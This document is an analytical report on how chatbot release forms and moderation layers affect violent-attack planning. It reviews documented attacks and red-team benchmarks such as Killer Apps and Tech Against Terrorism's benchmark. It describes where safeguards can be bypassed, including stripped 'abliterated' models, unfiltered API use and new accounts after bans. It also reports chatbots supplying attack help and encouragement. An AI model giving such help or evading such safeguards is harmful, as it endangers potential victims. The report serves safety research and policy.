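# Open-weight and lightly moderated chatbots: how release and moderation choices affect violent planning

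## Ways of releasing a chatbot and where its safeguards sit

A few people have used chatbots while planning to shoot, stab, bomb or assassinate someone. The answers such a person gets depend partly on how the developer trained the chatbot and partly on how the developer released it. Some chatbots run on the servers of a large company that filters the answers and reviews suspicious accounts, while others run on a private computer, where only the user sees the conversation.

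Violent planning here means planning physical attacks on people, mostly with ordinary weapons such as guns, knives and homemade bombs. Developers have aimed much of their safety testing at biological, chemical and cyber misuse instead. Those fields offer useful comparisons, but a safeguard built for them may do nothing to stop someone planning a shooting.

### From weights to a product

Every chatbot runs on a model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, in which each weight sets the strength of one connection between two units. During training, software adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The model's knowledge, whether of poetry or firearms, comes from this training and is stored in the weights, so anyone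 who has the file and the hardware to run it has the model.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer then refines the model in post-training by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

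To turn a model into a chatbot, a developer adds a chat window, web search, filters and hidden instructions. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with these other parts. Some safeguards are therefore inside the model and others are in the system around it. A developer who publishes only the model releases it without the system's safeguards.

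### Five forms of release

Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code are available to everyone. Five practical forms of release matter more for violent planning.

The most familiar way to release a chatbot is as a consumer app. ChatGPT, OpenAI's app, has more than 900 million weekly users, according to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), an audit of the differences between the app and other ways of accessing the same model. The company behind an app controls everything around the model, including the hidden instructions, the search function and the moderation.

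An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send text to a model and receive its replies, usually with fewer safeguards than the public app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports an audit that put questions to one GPT-5.3 model through both the API and the app. The audit kept the other differences between the two because they are part of what users encounter. It found that API scores did not reliably carry over to the app, so a safety test run through an API is weak evidence about the app.

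Many companies that offer a chatbot have not trained a model themselves. They rent one from a developer through an API and build a product on it, such as a customer-service assistant or a companion character. The company renting the model, called the operator, writes its own hidden instructions and signs up its own users, so the developer may know who the operator is but not who its users are.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and change it, and nobody can recall it. People often call these models "open source", although most developers don't release the training code and data. Large models need more computing power than most households own, and cloud companies run them for paying customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured such services and found that a model's name does not determine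 how it behaves. Hosts offer the same DeepSeek or Qwen model (both Chinese) at different prices and with different safeguards.

The last form is an open-weight model on a private computer. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, found that their motives were mostly ordinary. One member worked with therapy patients and had to protect their privacy. Others wanted a model that would not change without notice, or wanted to experiment without ongoing charges. Some objected to "paternalistic" filters and preferred to set their own safety standards. Members conceded that open models lagged behind closed ones and that central servers often handled heavy work more efficiently. Any rule aimed at the rare attacker would also affect these users.

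Every form except the private computer is a hosted chatbot, which runs on a company's servers, where the company can filter, log, update or withdraw it. Control can therefore be lost at two points, first when the developer publishes the weights and again when someone runs a copy on a private computer, but the literature tends to treat these as one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws a single boundary at publication, after which the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch usage or shut the system down. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) likewise holds that access controls cannot apply to open-weight models. This is true of the weights in general, but a company that hosts a copy on its servers still has most of the powers over that copy that the developer gave up, and nobody has them over a copy on a private computer.

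### The layers of protection and who controls them

Refusal training is the first layer of safeguards and the only one included when the weights are released. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that it trains its models to refuse "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence" while still answering historical, factual or preventive questions. Only the developer can change this layer until the weights are published, after which anyone with a copy can too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) judge in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can at best make this laborious.

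Runtime safeguards are the filters, hidden instructions, age checks and other measures applied while a model runs, and whoever runs the model controls them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer's paper on its open-weight reasoning model, describes the filter on DeepSeek's own service. An automatic screen flags suspicious conversations, and a second model checks them against written standards, which bar help with violent crime and terrorism. The system then decides whether to retract the answer. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that a user who has the model can leave the filter off.

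Sometimes the customer sets the strength of the filter. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found a different arrangement at each of the four large providers it compared. Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers. Google lets customers set thresholds for several categories of harm. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a configurable filter. OpenAI offers a free checking service that the customer's software has to call.

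In account monitoring, a company looks for patterns across messages and for the person behind them. OpenAI says it uses automated tools to flag conversations and trained staff to read the flagged ones in context. The staff can ban the user, look for the same user's other accounts and, if they see an imminent and credible risk to others, notify the police, which is called a referral. Monitoring of this kind requires a record of the messages and some idea of who wrote them. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have the content of their messages left out of those logs.

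The final layer of safeguards is the ability to withdraw a model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release it can neither add protections against a determined attacker nor revoke access, and that other developers may have to rebuild the safeguards included in its own products. Websites that distribute models can still delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misusers but not much of one to motivated people.

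The table shows who can still act after release.

| Form | Update | Filter | Log | Ban | Refer to police | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| API | Developer | Developer and customer | Developer, unless the customer has an exemption; customer | Developer, by closing the customer's account | Developer, if it can read the content; customer | Developer |
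| Another company's product on the API | Developer changes the model, operator the product | Both | Operator; developer in part | Operator bans the user; developer can cut off the operator | Mainly the operator, who may know the user | Either |
| Open-weight model on a cloud host | Host, for its own copy | Host and customer | Host, if it stores content; customer | Host | Host or customer, if either has the record | Host, for its own copy |
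| Open-weight model on a private computer | User only | User only | User only | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

An entry in the table means that someone has the power to act. It does not mean that they use it.

### One request by five routes

Suppose a man types that he wants to kill the manager who dismissed him, and asks for help with a plan.

If someone asks for help planning violence in the ChatGPT app, the model should refuse. If it does not, OpenAI's automated tools can block the reply or warn the user. A reviewer may also read the conversation, close the account and refer the case for a decision on whether to contact the police, but only if an automated system has flagged the conversation.

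If he opens his own API account, the model still has its refusal training, but he can leave out the moderation service. OpenAI also runs its own classifiers, programs that sort requests by risk, on API traffic to GPT-5 and later models. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. That timetable suits a business with a few badly behaved customers, but it is slow when the account belongs to a man with a grudge.

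If someone planning violence uses a product that another company has built on OpenAI's models, the safeguards depend heavily on that company. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises these operators to filter content, require users to log in and send a stable identifier for each user, which the operator scrambles first so that OpenAI does not learn the user's name. The identifier is optional, but without it OpenAI cannot block one person without cutting off the whole product. Even with an identifier, OpenAI currently names only biological or chemical activity as grounds for blocking an individual, so a plan to shoot a manager might not lead to a block. An intermediary can make individual users harder to distinguish. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other companies' models, sends a scrambled identity to providers that require one, but all requests without a user identifier share a single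 identity for the whole account.

The operator may also have arranged for OpenAI to keep none of its messages. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI's staff cannot read a customer's messages even when an automated system flags them, but they learn the type of activity and can act against the customer on that basis. OpenAI reserves the right to end this arrangement for a particular customer to investigate severe risks. Otherwise, a useful call to the police would have to come from the operator, whom OpenAI makes responsible for its users' conduct and for any legally required reporting.

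When a cloud host runs an open-weight model, the developer doesn't receive users' requests unless it is also the host. The model may refuse a request, and the host may filter it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks on its model-hosting service, with content stored or reviewed only in limited circumstances that vary by model. If one host turns a user away, he can try another that sells the same model with weaker safeguards.

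When someone planning violence runs a chatbot on their own computer, refusal training is the only safeguard. If the model refuses, no one else learns of the request, and the person can look for a version that doesn't refuse. After that, anyone who stops them will have to notice something outside the chat, such as a purchase or a remark to a friend.

### Published weights, weak moderation and removed refusals

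Public argument often treats "open", "unmoderated" and "uncensored" as one thing. They are three, and each can occur without the others.

DeepSeek tested its own open-weight model, R1, with and without a filter. Its staff wrote 1,120 test questions in 28 categories of harm, half in Chinese and half in English, and used a GPT-4o model to grade the answers. With the same weights, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time without the filter and 8.5% with it. For illegal and criminal behaviour, a category that includes violence and terrorism but also gambling and drugs, the rate fell from 28.9% to 6.6%. The filter also raised the share of flat rejections from 5.6% to 27.3% of answers. OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, tested with whatever external controls it had, gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time, much closer to R1's rate without the filter than with it.

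These results come from a company's test using its own questions, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking of rival models deserves little weight today. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered runs is more reliable because both used the same questions and grader.

A lightly moderated chatbot is a hosted chatbot whose operator applies few or weak runtime safeguards and does little to review accounts. Even a model whose weights are secret can be deployed this way, because an operator can rent access to it without adding a filter, requiring a login or reading reports. These gaps can be fixed after release, since the operator can add a filter at any time and the developer can cut off the operator's access.

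A stripped model is an open-weight model whose refusals a third party has removed, often labeled "uncensored" or "abliterated". Casper and colleagues put the number of text models altered to disable safeguards in the thousands. Publishing a model's weights lets others strip it, but an unaltered copy keeps its refusal training even when it runs on a laptop. Ansari finds that altering a model defeats the safeguards inside it, while controls on the platform outside can persist. A cloud host could therefore still filter a stripped model's answers and close the account of a user who wants to kill his manager, but if he runs the model on his own computer, no safeguards remain.

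## How people planning violence have used chatbots

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which someone used AI to help prepare or carry out violence, according to its press release *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The London non-profit, which works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tracks incidents of terrorism, violent extremism and mass violence, and counts a case if AI "acted as an operational assistant". The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths.

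The tracker's death total is easy to misread because it can include deaths that would have happened without a chatbot. If a man asked a chatbot for help and then shot ten people with a gun he already owned, all ten deaths could be counted, even if the chatbot made no difference. The tracker shows that attackers use chatbots, but not that any attack depended on one. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found no public case up to September 2025 in which AI appeared to have supplied a capability that was hard to get elsewhere.

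In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) report a clear rise in cases of AI use that year, based on their own database of plots. Some of this rise would have happened even if attackers had no special interest in AI. Wells points out that many people now ask a chatbot what they used to ask a search engine, so chatbots will turn up in more investigations.

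### The best documented cases

The evidence is strongest where police or lawyers have the actual conversations. In January 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had used ChatGPT and other generative AI to help plan the explosion, according to Michigan Public's *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025). They had his laptop, phone and smartwatch. The Washington Examiner's *Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT and other AI to help plan attack* (2025) reported that his ChatGPT searches included questions about weapons and one about the law.

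Investigators in Vienna also found chat logs, in a case where the planning was less advanced. Broekaert and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes the April 2025 arrest of an 18-year-old inspired by the Islamic State. His ChatGPT logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but investigators found no imminent plot.

The most complete set of conversations concerns the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports on a court filing that quotes conversations spanning more than a year. The plaintiffs suing OpenAI chose which passages to quote.

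The public knows less about what the chatbot did in other cases. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. According to Wells, the teenager also used AI to prepare the attack. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi.

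Reports on two cases do not name the AI tool. Newser's *With Help of AI, Man Built 7 Bombs in NYC Plot* (2025) covers federal charges against a 55-year-old man who, prosecutors say, built bombs with AI guidance and took them to Manhattan. In Montreal, police arrested a teenager over a suspected plan to attack a school and alleged that he had used AI, according to ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*.

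| Date and place | Tool | Release form | Kind of help | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, Las Vegas | ChatGPT and other AI | ChatGPT hosted; others not named | Information | Vehicle explosion; attacker shot himself | Police, in Michigan Public and Washington Examiner |
| April 2025, Vienna | ChatGPT | Hosted | Information | Arrest; no imminent plot found | Chat logs, in Broekaert and Clarke |
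| May 2025, Pirkkala | ChatGPT | Hosted | Writing; other preparation | School stabbing | News and research reports, in DW and Wells |
| June 2025, New York | Not named | Unknown | Information (alleged) | Arrest and federal charges | Prosecutors, in Newser; suspect's statement, in Wells |
| November 2025, New Delhi | ChatGPT | Hosted | Information | Deadly explosion | Tech Against Terrorism, in McElroy |
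| February 2026, Tumbler Ridge | ChatGPT | Hosted | Information, logistics, writing, avoiding detection, encouragement (all alleged) | Eight people killed and 27 wounded; attacker killed herself | Court filing, in ABC News |
| August 2026, Montreal | Not named | Unknown | Not disclosed | Arrest | Police, in ICCT |

### What people asked for

In these cases, chatbots most often helped by providing information. Some users asked about explosives, while others asked questions that thousands of harmless people ask, such as whether a state allows fireworks. The same answer can help a curious reader or an attacker, and the chatbot often has only the conversation to tell them apart.

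Logistical help turns information into a plan suited to a particular person. Broekaert and Webber found that some plotters used chatbots for personalised guidance, including on obtaining materials. The Tumbler Ridge filing alleges that a chatbot helped with equipment and timing. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer follow-up questions when something goes wrong.

Some attackers want help with writing or images. The Pirkkala manifesto is one example. The Tumbler Ridge shooter also allegedly had ChatGPT write an imaginary news report about her, and Broekaert and Webber found people generating images of the attack they were planning. This kind of help doesn't make a weapon more dangerous, but it may matter to someone who wants an audience. The requests can reveal an intention that a factual question would not, but they can also be hard to interpret. DW reports that the man suspected of starting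 the Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to generate images of burning cities, which could be evidence of a plan or just of his taste in images.

The Tumbler Ridge filing and accounts from Nigeria both mention chatbot help with avoiding detection. A chatbot can also make someone harder to detect without giving advice on secrecy. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, considers whether future AI could reduce plotters' need to contact other people for support. Those contacts give the police a chance to hear about a plot.

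Chatbots can offer encouragement, the kind of help a search engine is least able to give. According to the Tumbler Ridge filing, ChatGPT told the shooter that killing a certain number of people would make her famous and admired. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone attackers used to get support from "virtual planners", people in conflict zones who coached them over social media, and that some now turn to chatbots instead. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, said AI can validate a person's grievances before any planning starts, but that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is creating more terrorists.

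Some of these kinds of help are easier to find afterwards than others. A manifesto often becomes public because the attacker wants people to read it. Encouragement may build up over months of conversation, and outsiders learn of it only if someone releases a long transcript. Tumbler Ridge is the only case in the table with alleged encouragement, but it also has the most published conversation, so attackers elsewhere may have received encouragement that nobody has reported.

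### What former Boko Haram members described

Most known cases involve one person or a small cell. The best evidence about a large armed group comes from a July 2026 study of the two rival factions of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees quoted in press reports include former commanders and fighters.

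The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the study's interviews to 2025 and 2026, but eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that the study covers the use of AI in 2023 and 2024, with one former member able to describe 2025.

The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They said the group used these tools before attacks to identify captured equipment, fix weapons and improve explosive devices. It also sought tactical advice during operations and used AI afterwards to work out what had gone wrong. Some requests were fairly ordinary, such as questions about modifying motorcycles.

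Few members could use the tools themselves. Both factions had specialist AI units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions, and lower-ranking fighters passed their questions to these units or to commanders. Foreign jihadists ran training sessions, including one for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The chatbots sometimes refused requests, but former members said trained users could often get the help anyway.

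All of this evidence comes from what people remember and choose to tell. Without the group's chat logs, a reader cannot check what a chatbot answered or whether anyone followed the advice. The 27 people also came from the same two factions and may have heard the same stories, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Because the group's leaders had invested in AI, members might easily overestimate how much it helped.

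Claims about results are the hardest to check. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI to send smaller units, but he also said 60 of 200 fighters had died in an earlier attack. Commanders might have drawn the same lesson from the losses alone. Juelich's study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible, or test whether current safeguards would stop the same requests. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) concludes that such groups are "automating operational planning", which is too strong for accounts of people typing questions and passing on the answers.

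The interviews are much better evidence that the group used AI at all. In September 2025, Wells judged from public cases that terrorists were adopting generative AI slowly and piecemeal. If Juelich's interviewees are right, foreign trainers had already spent about two years teaching Boko Haram commanders to use it, and outsiders had largely missed this.

### Where the stripped models are

Every case in the table with a named tool involves ChatGPT, a hosted chatbot. The former Boko Haram members also named mainstream services. Because Meta and DeepSeek have also published model weights, it is impossible to tell from a name alone where a model ran. However, the accounts and subscriptions described in the interviews suggest that the members used hosted chatbots.

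There is little evidence that people have used models with their safeguards removed in actual plots. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes a message in a pro-ISIS chat room whose writer claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a well-known American building. The account came from the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit. NPR does not name the model or report any sign of a real plot, so the claim may have been a boast.

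Broekaert and Clarke found related discussions on the main chat server for Islamic State supporters in April 2026. One user recommended chatbots that run locally because they would not send questions to companies "that may report you to the feds". Another reported using a local model to write code. Broekaert and Clarke also cite researchers who suspect that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel used open models to modify drones, though they say more evidence is needed. Extremists know that local models are private, and some have tried them, but nobody has linked these conversations to an attack.

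No publicly reported prosecution for planning violence seems to involve a defendant who used a local model or one stripped of its safeguards. The New York and Montreal cases might have involved one, since the reports refer only to "AI".

### What attackers prefer and what investigators can see

ChatGPT's popularity explains part of the pattern. It has so many users that it would probably be the most common chatbot among attackers even if they ignored safeguards and privacy when choosing one.

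People planning violence may also have practical reasons to stay with hosted chatbots. A local model takes some setup and is usually less capable, while a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework already has an account. Attackers tend to choose dependable methods. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. After OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, she returned to ChatGPT with another, according to the court filing.

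The Boko Haram study is the best evidence for a preference for hosted chatbots over local models. It draws on interviews with former members, who could describe using either kind, so its findings do not depend on a company keeping logs. The factions had laptops, specialists and foreign trainers, yet the accounts that reached the press describe hosted services. Consistent with this preference, DW reports that Moonshot's researchers saw extremists sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, and Broekaert and Clarke found that an Islamic State magazine's privacy advice favoured a hosted chatbot that promised not to collect personal identifiers.

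However, the interviews mostly describe 2023 and 2024, when models with their refusals removed were scarcer. Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, listed about 600 of these "abliterated" models in 2024 and more than 6,000 when NPR reported in 2026. Removing refusals used to take expertise, but now takes very little. A group's choice in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what a similar group would choose today.

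The other explanation is that investigators cannot see most uses of local models, because these leave no company log. DW quotes an expert who told a British parliamentary inquiry that court filings and forensic reports increasingly document suspects' chat logs. Using a local model may leave traces on a computer, but someone has to seize the computer, look for them and make the finding public. DW notes that security agencies often don't release details of how attackers used AI.

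Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose one in five plotters who use AI runs a local model. If all cases were equally likely to become public, a list of 30 would contain no local model only about once in 800 times. Now suppose that half of the plotters who use hosted chatbots become known as AI users, but only one in twenty of those who use local models do. Local models would then make up about 2.4% of known cases, and a list of 30 would contain none nearly half the time. The table has only five cases with a named tool, and even if all cases were equally likely to become public, five would include no local model about a third of the time.

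Broekaert and Clarke argue that the small number of documented AI-assisted plots reflects limited visibility and "not the absence of such plots". They are right that the record is incomplete, and the Boko Haram study supports this. But missing records cannot show how many plots are missing or which models the plotters used. The gaps are consistent with many hidden users of models stripped of safeguards, or with almost none.

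Completed attacks are a fairer sample than foiled plots, because they become known whatever software the attacker used. The attacks in Las Vegas, Pirkkala, New Delhi and Tumbler Ridge all involved ChatGPT, which is weak evidence that attackers use it because it is popular or because they prefer it. But the sample is tiny, and records may list an attacker who used a local model as having used no AI.

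Searches of seized computers could show whether attackers prefer hosted chatbots or whether investigators are missing local models. Police would have to check for local models in every serious case, even when nobody suspects AI use, and record the name of any model they find and whether it ran locally. If thorough searches kept finding only hosted chatbots, attackers would probably be choosing them. If local models turned up mainly on computers seized for reasons unrelated to AI, the present record would be missing them. Interviews with people who recently left armed groups could test the same question, if interviewers asked both which chatbot they used and where it ran.

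## Testing whether a chatbot will help

The known cases show what a few attackers got from the chatbots they used. They cannot show what another chatbot would have answered, or how often the same one would have refused. Testers can measure this by posing as someone planning violence, sending the same requests to many chatbots, and counting how often each one helps or refuses.

Most tests count compliance, which in this field means giving the harmful help the user asked for. Companies also use the word to mean obeying a safety policy, which is nearly the opposite. Some answers open with a warning or even a refusal and then give the help anyway. Testers call this hedged compliance, and a grader who reads only the first sentence can mistake it for a refusal.

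Three projects in 2026 tested whether chatbots would help with physical attacks specifically. In March, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published *Killer Apps*, a test of ten consumer chatbots. Tech Against Terrorism released a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in July, and results from a much larger version followed in October. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested four hosted chatbots and published the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

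The headlines were that eight in ten chatbots helped, a third of responses helped, three in five models failed, and all four platforms produced attack plans. These figures can all be right because each measures something different.

### The choices behind a result

A tester has to pose as some kind of user, and in *Killer Apps* the testers posed as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. A company may protect a child's account more strictly than an adult's, so this persona could make a chatbot look safer than it would be for a grown man. The persona also affects how a bad answer should be judged, because most people would want a chatbot to be more careful with a distressed child than with an adult asking the same question, even though the child would find it harder to buy a gun.

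Compliance depends heavily on the reason the user gives. Requests in the July pilot came in three versions, with a violent purpose, an innocent purpose or no stated purpose. Compliance rose from 17% for the violent version to 42% for the innocent one, although the technical content was the same. The 17% is alarming because the user had stated an intent to harm. The 42% is harder to judge because it includes answers that an honest user with the same question would have wanted, so a test that uses only innocent reasons partly measures how useful a model is.

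The testers in *Killer Apps* took a middle course by giving clues to the user's intentions. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, these included racist remarks, anti-Semitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels (an online subculture of men hostile to women). Whether an answer counts as a failure depends on how much the chatbot should have inferred from the clues.

The pilot used one question and one graded answer, with no second attempt after a refusal. A longer conversation gives a chatbot more evidence about the user, which should make refusal easier, but it also gives the user more chances to get help. If a chatbot refused 80% of the time and each attempt were independent, a user who asked five times would get help at least once about two-thirds of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so only a test with long conversations can show which effect is stronger.

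Tech Against Terrorism calls its single-question results a "deliberately conservative floor". That is reasonable for the model alone, but less clearly so for a hosted chatbot, where the company might close the account of someone who kept asking.

Some harm appears only in conversation. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes the Elevate benchmark, which tested how 11 chatbots respond when a user brings them a grievance. The Christchurch Call Foundation, set up after the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, developed the benchmark with a partner organisation. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* cites the attacks at Tumbler Ridge and Pirkkala among the reasons for the work. A chatbot could refuse every question about weapons and still do badly on such a test if it agreed with a user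 for weeks that his enemies deserve to suffer.

The tester must also choose between the app and the API. Scores from one do not reliably carry over to the other, so the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) treats them as separate systems. *Killer Apps* used accounts on consumer products, so its rates reflect what an ordinary user would have seen. An open-weight model has no single app, so its score reflects both the weights and whatever the tester's host adds. DeepSeek's own test of R1 showed how much a filter can change the rate of unsafe answers.

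Graders make mistakes that can skew a chatbot's score. Suppose a grader misses 10% of the answers that give help and mistakes 5% of refusals for help. A chatbot that helps 10% of the time will then score 13.5%, which makes it look more dangerous than it is, while one that helps 90% of the time will score 81.5%, which makes it look safer. Some grading also requires expertise. Almost anyone can tell whether an answer names a weapon, but it takes an expert to tell whether the advice would work.

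The last choice is what to count as help. In the July pilot, 57% of responses were full refusals and 15% were hedged compliance. Counting everything except a full refusal as help gives a rate of 43%, which falls to 28% if answers with warnings also count as refusals. Tech Against Terrorism itself judged that around a third of the same responses gave "usable uplift", meaning help beyond what a web search easily finds.

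ICCT reports that a third of the 27 models in the pilot gave helpful responses, but the figure refers to a third of the responses, not a third of the models. Those responses could come from nine models that always help, which would leave a buyer 18 safe models to choose from, or from all 27 models each helping a third of the time, which would leave none.

### *Killer Apps*

The testers worked in November and December 2025, with accounts in the United States and Ireland. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026), CCDH and CNN published the results on 11 March. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and bombings. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026) describes a conversation in which the supposed teenager showed signs of mental distress, asked about past acts of violence and then asked about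 targets and weapons. The ten chatbots produced 720 responses, or 72 each, an average of four per scenario.

Engadget reports that about 75% of the responses gave help. The rates varied widely between products. ASIS gives the rates for the two worst performers, Perplexity and Meta AI. MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026) gives refusal rates for the two best, Claude and Snapchat's My AI. Voronoi (2026), a data graphics site, gives the rate at which Claude helped.

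| Chatbot | Gave help | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 0% |
| Meta AI | 97% | At most 3% |
| ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | More than 50% each, about 80% on average | Less than 50% each |
| Snapchat My AI | At most 46% | 54% |
| Claude | 31% | 68% |

The average for the six products in the middle row is calculated from the overall rate of 75%. The "eight in ten" headline counts products that helped in more than half of their responses, so it would exclude a chatbot that helped 49% of the time.

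Gizmodo calls My AI a ChatGPT wrapper, meaning a product that another company has built around OpenAI's technology, but My AI refused in most cases and ChatGPT did not. The two products may have run different versions of the model, but the result fits the earlier point that an operator's own instructions and filters can change what users get. Here they may have made My AI more cautious than ChatGPT.

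CCDH also recorded whether chatbots tried to talk the user out of violence, which happened in only 12% of all responses. Claude did so in 76% of its responses, accounting for nearly two-thirds of all the discouragement in the test. Claude refused only 68% of the time, so some of its discouraging responses must also have contained help, which is hedged compliance.

At the other extreme, Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases, according to IBTimes UK. DeepSeek's model wished one would-be attacker a "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to CCDH's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. The model apparently gave a polite answer to the last question, one that might suit a hunter, without taking into account anything that came before it.

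The information CCDH counted as help includes places to buy weapons near a given location, the weapons best suited to mass harm, and maps or layouts of schools and political offices, according to its slides on the European Commission's site Better Internet for Kids (2026). Many schools publish maps of their own buildings, so a chatbot that supplies one to someone who has just hinted at a massacre may not have made the massacre any easier, though it has still failed in an important way. The 75% therefore measures how readily chatbots help, but is a poor guide to how much danger that help adds.

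Several of the companies replied that they had made their chatbots safer since the tests. That may be true, and it is a fair objection to using rates from late 2025 as a guide to today's products. In October 2026, when the tests were at least nine months old, CCDH was still telling the New York City Council that eight in ten chatbots helped plan attacks (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

A newer model is not always safer, however. In an earlier CCDH test on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug abuse, 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% of GPT-4's. The test did not cover violence, but it shows why a new model needs to be tested again with the same questions, even if the company gives assurances about its safety.

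Gizmodo made a different criticism, calling the findings "limited in their scope and statistical rigor". This does little to weaken the main result, because all 72 of Perplexity's answers were helpful and no plausible sampling error would turn that into a good record. The criticism matters more for ranking products with similar results.

### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

The July pilot tested 26 ways terrorists could misuse AI, taken from a list of about 150. It sent almost 2,500 requests, all in English, to 27 models. The models ranged from small ones with 7 billion parameters, which a home computer can run, to the largest commercial systems.

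Refusal rates for each subject are more useful than the overall rate for assessing ordinary violence, because a man with a grudge against his manager is more likely to use a gun or a knife than a bomb. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of requests about knives, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. Developers seem to have trained hardest against the requests that sound most like terrorism.

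This also means the overall refusal rate depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten questions concerned explosives and the rest firearms, these models would refuse about 75% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the same models would refuse about 38% of the time.

The larger run tested more than 130 models on hundreds of requests, and three in five models failed. Some requests were blunter than most real attackers would be. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) quotes one that began "I am a terrorist and I intend to cause mass harm".

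A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This is a severe standard. If a test has 100 questions on such subjects and a model has a 1% chance of fully answering each one, it will fail in 63% of runs, and adding questions will make it fail more often. The rule makes sense if one good answer is all an attacker needs. But "three in five failed" and "eight in ten helped" aren't comparable, because they describe different faults. Claude, the best performer in *Killer Apps*, helped in 31% of its responses and might well have failed under the October rule.

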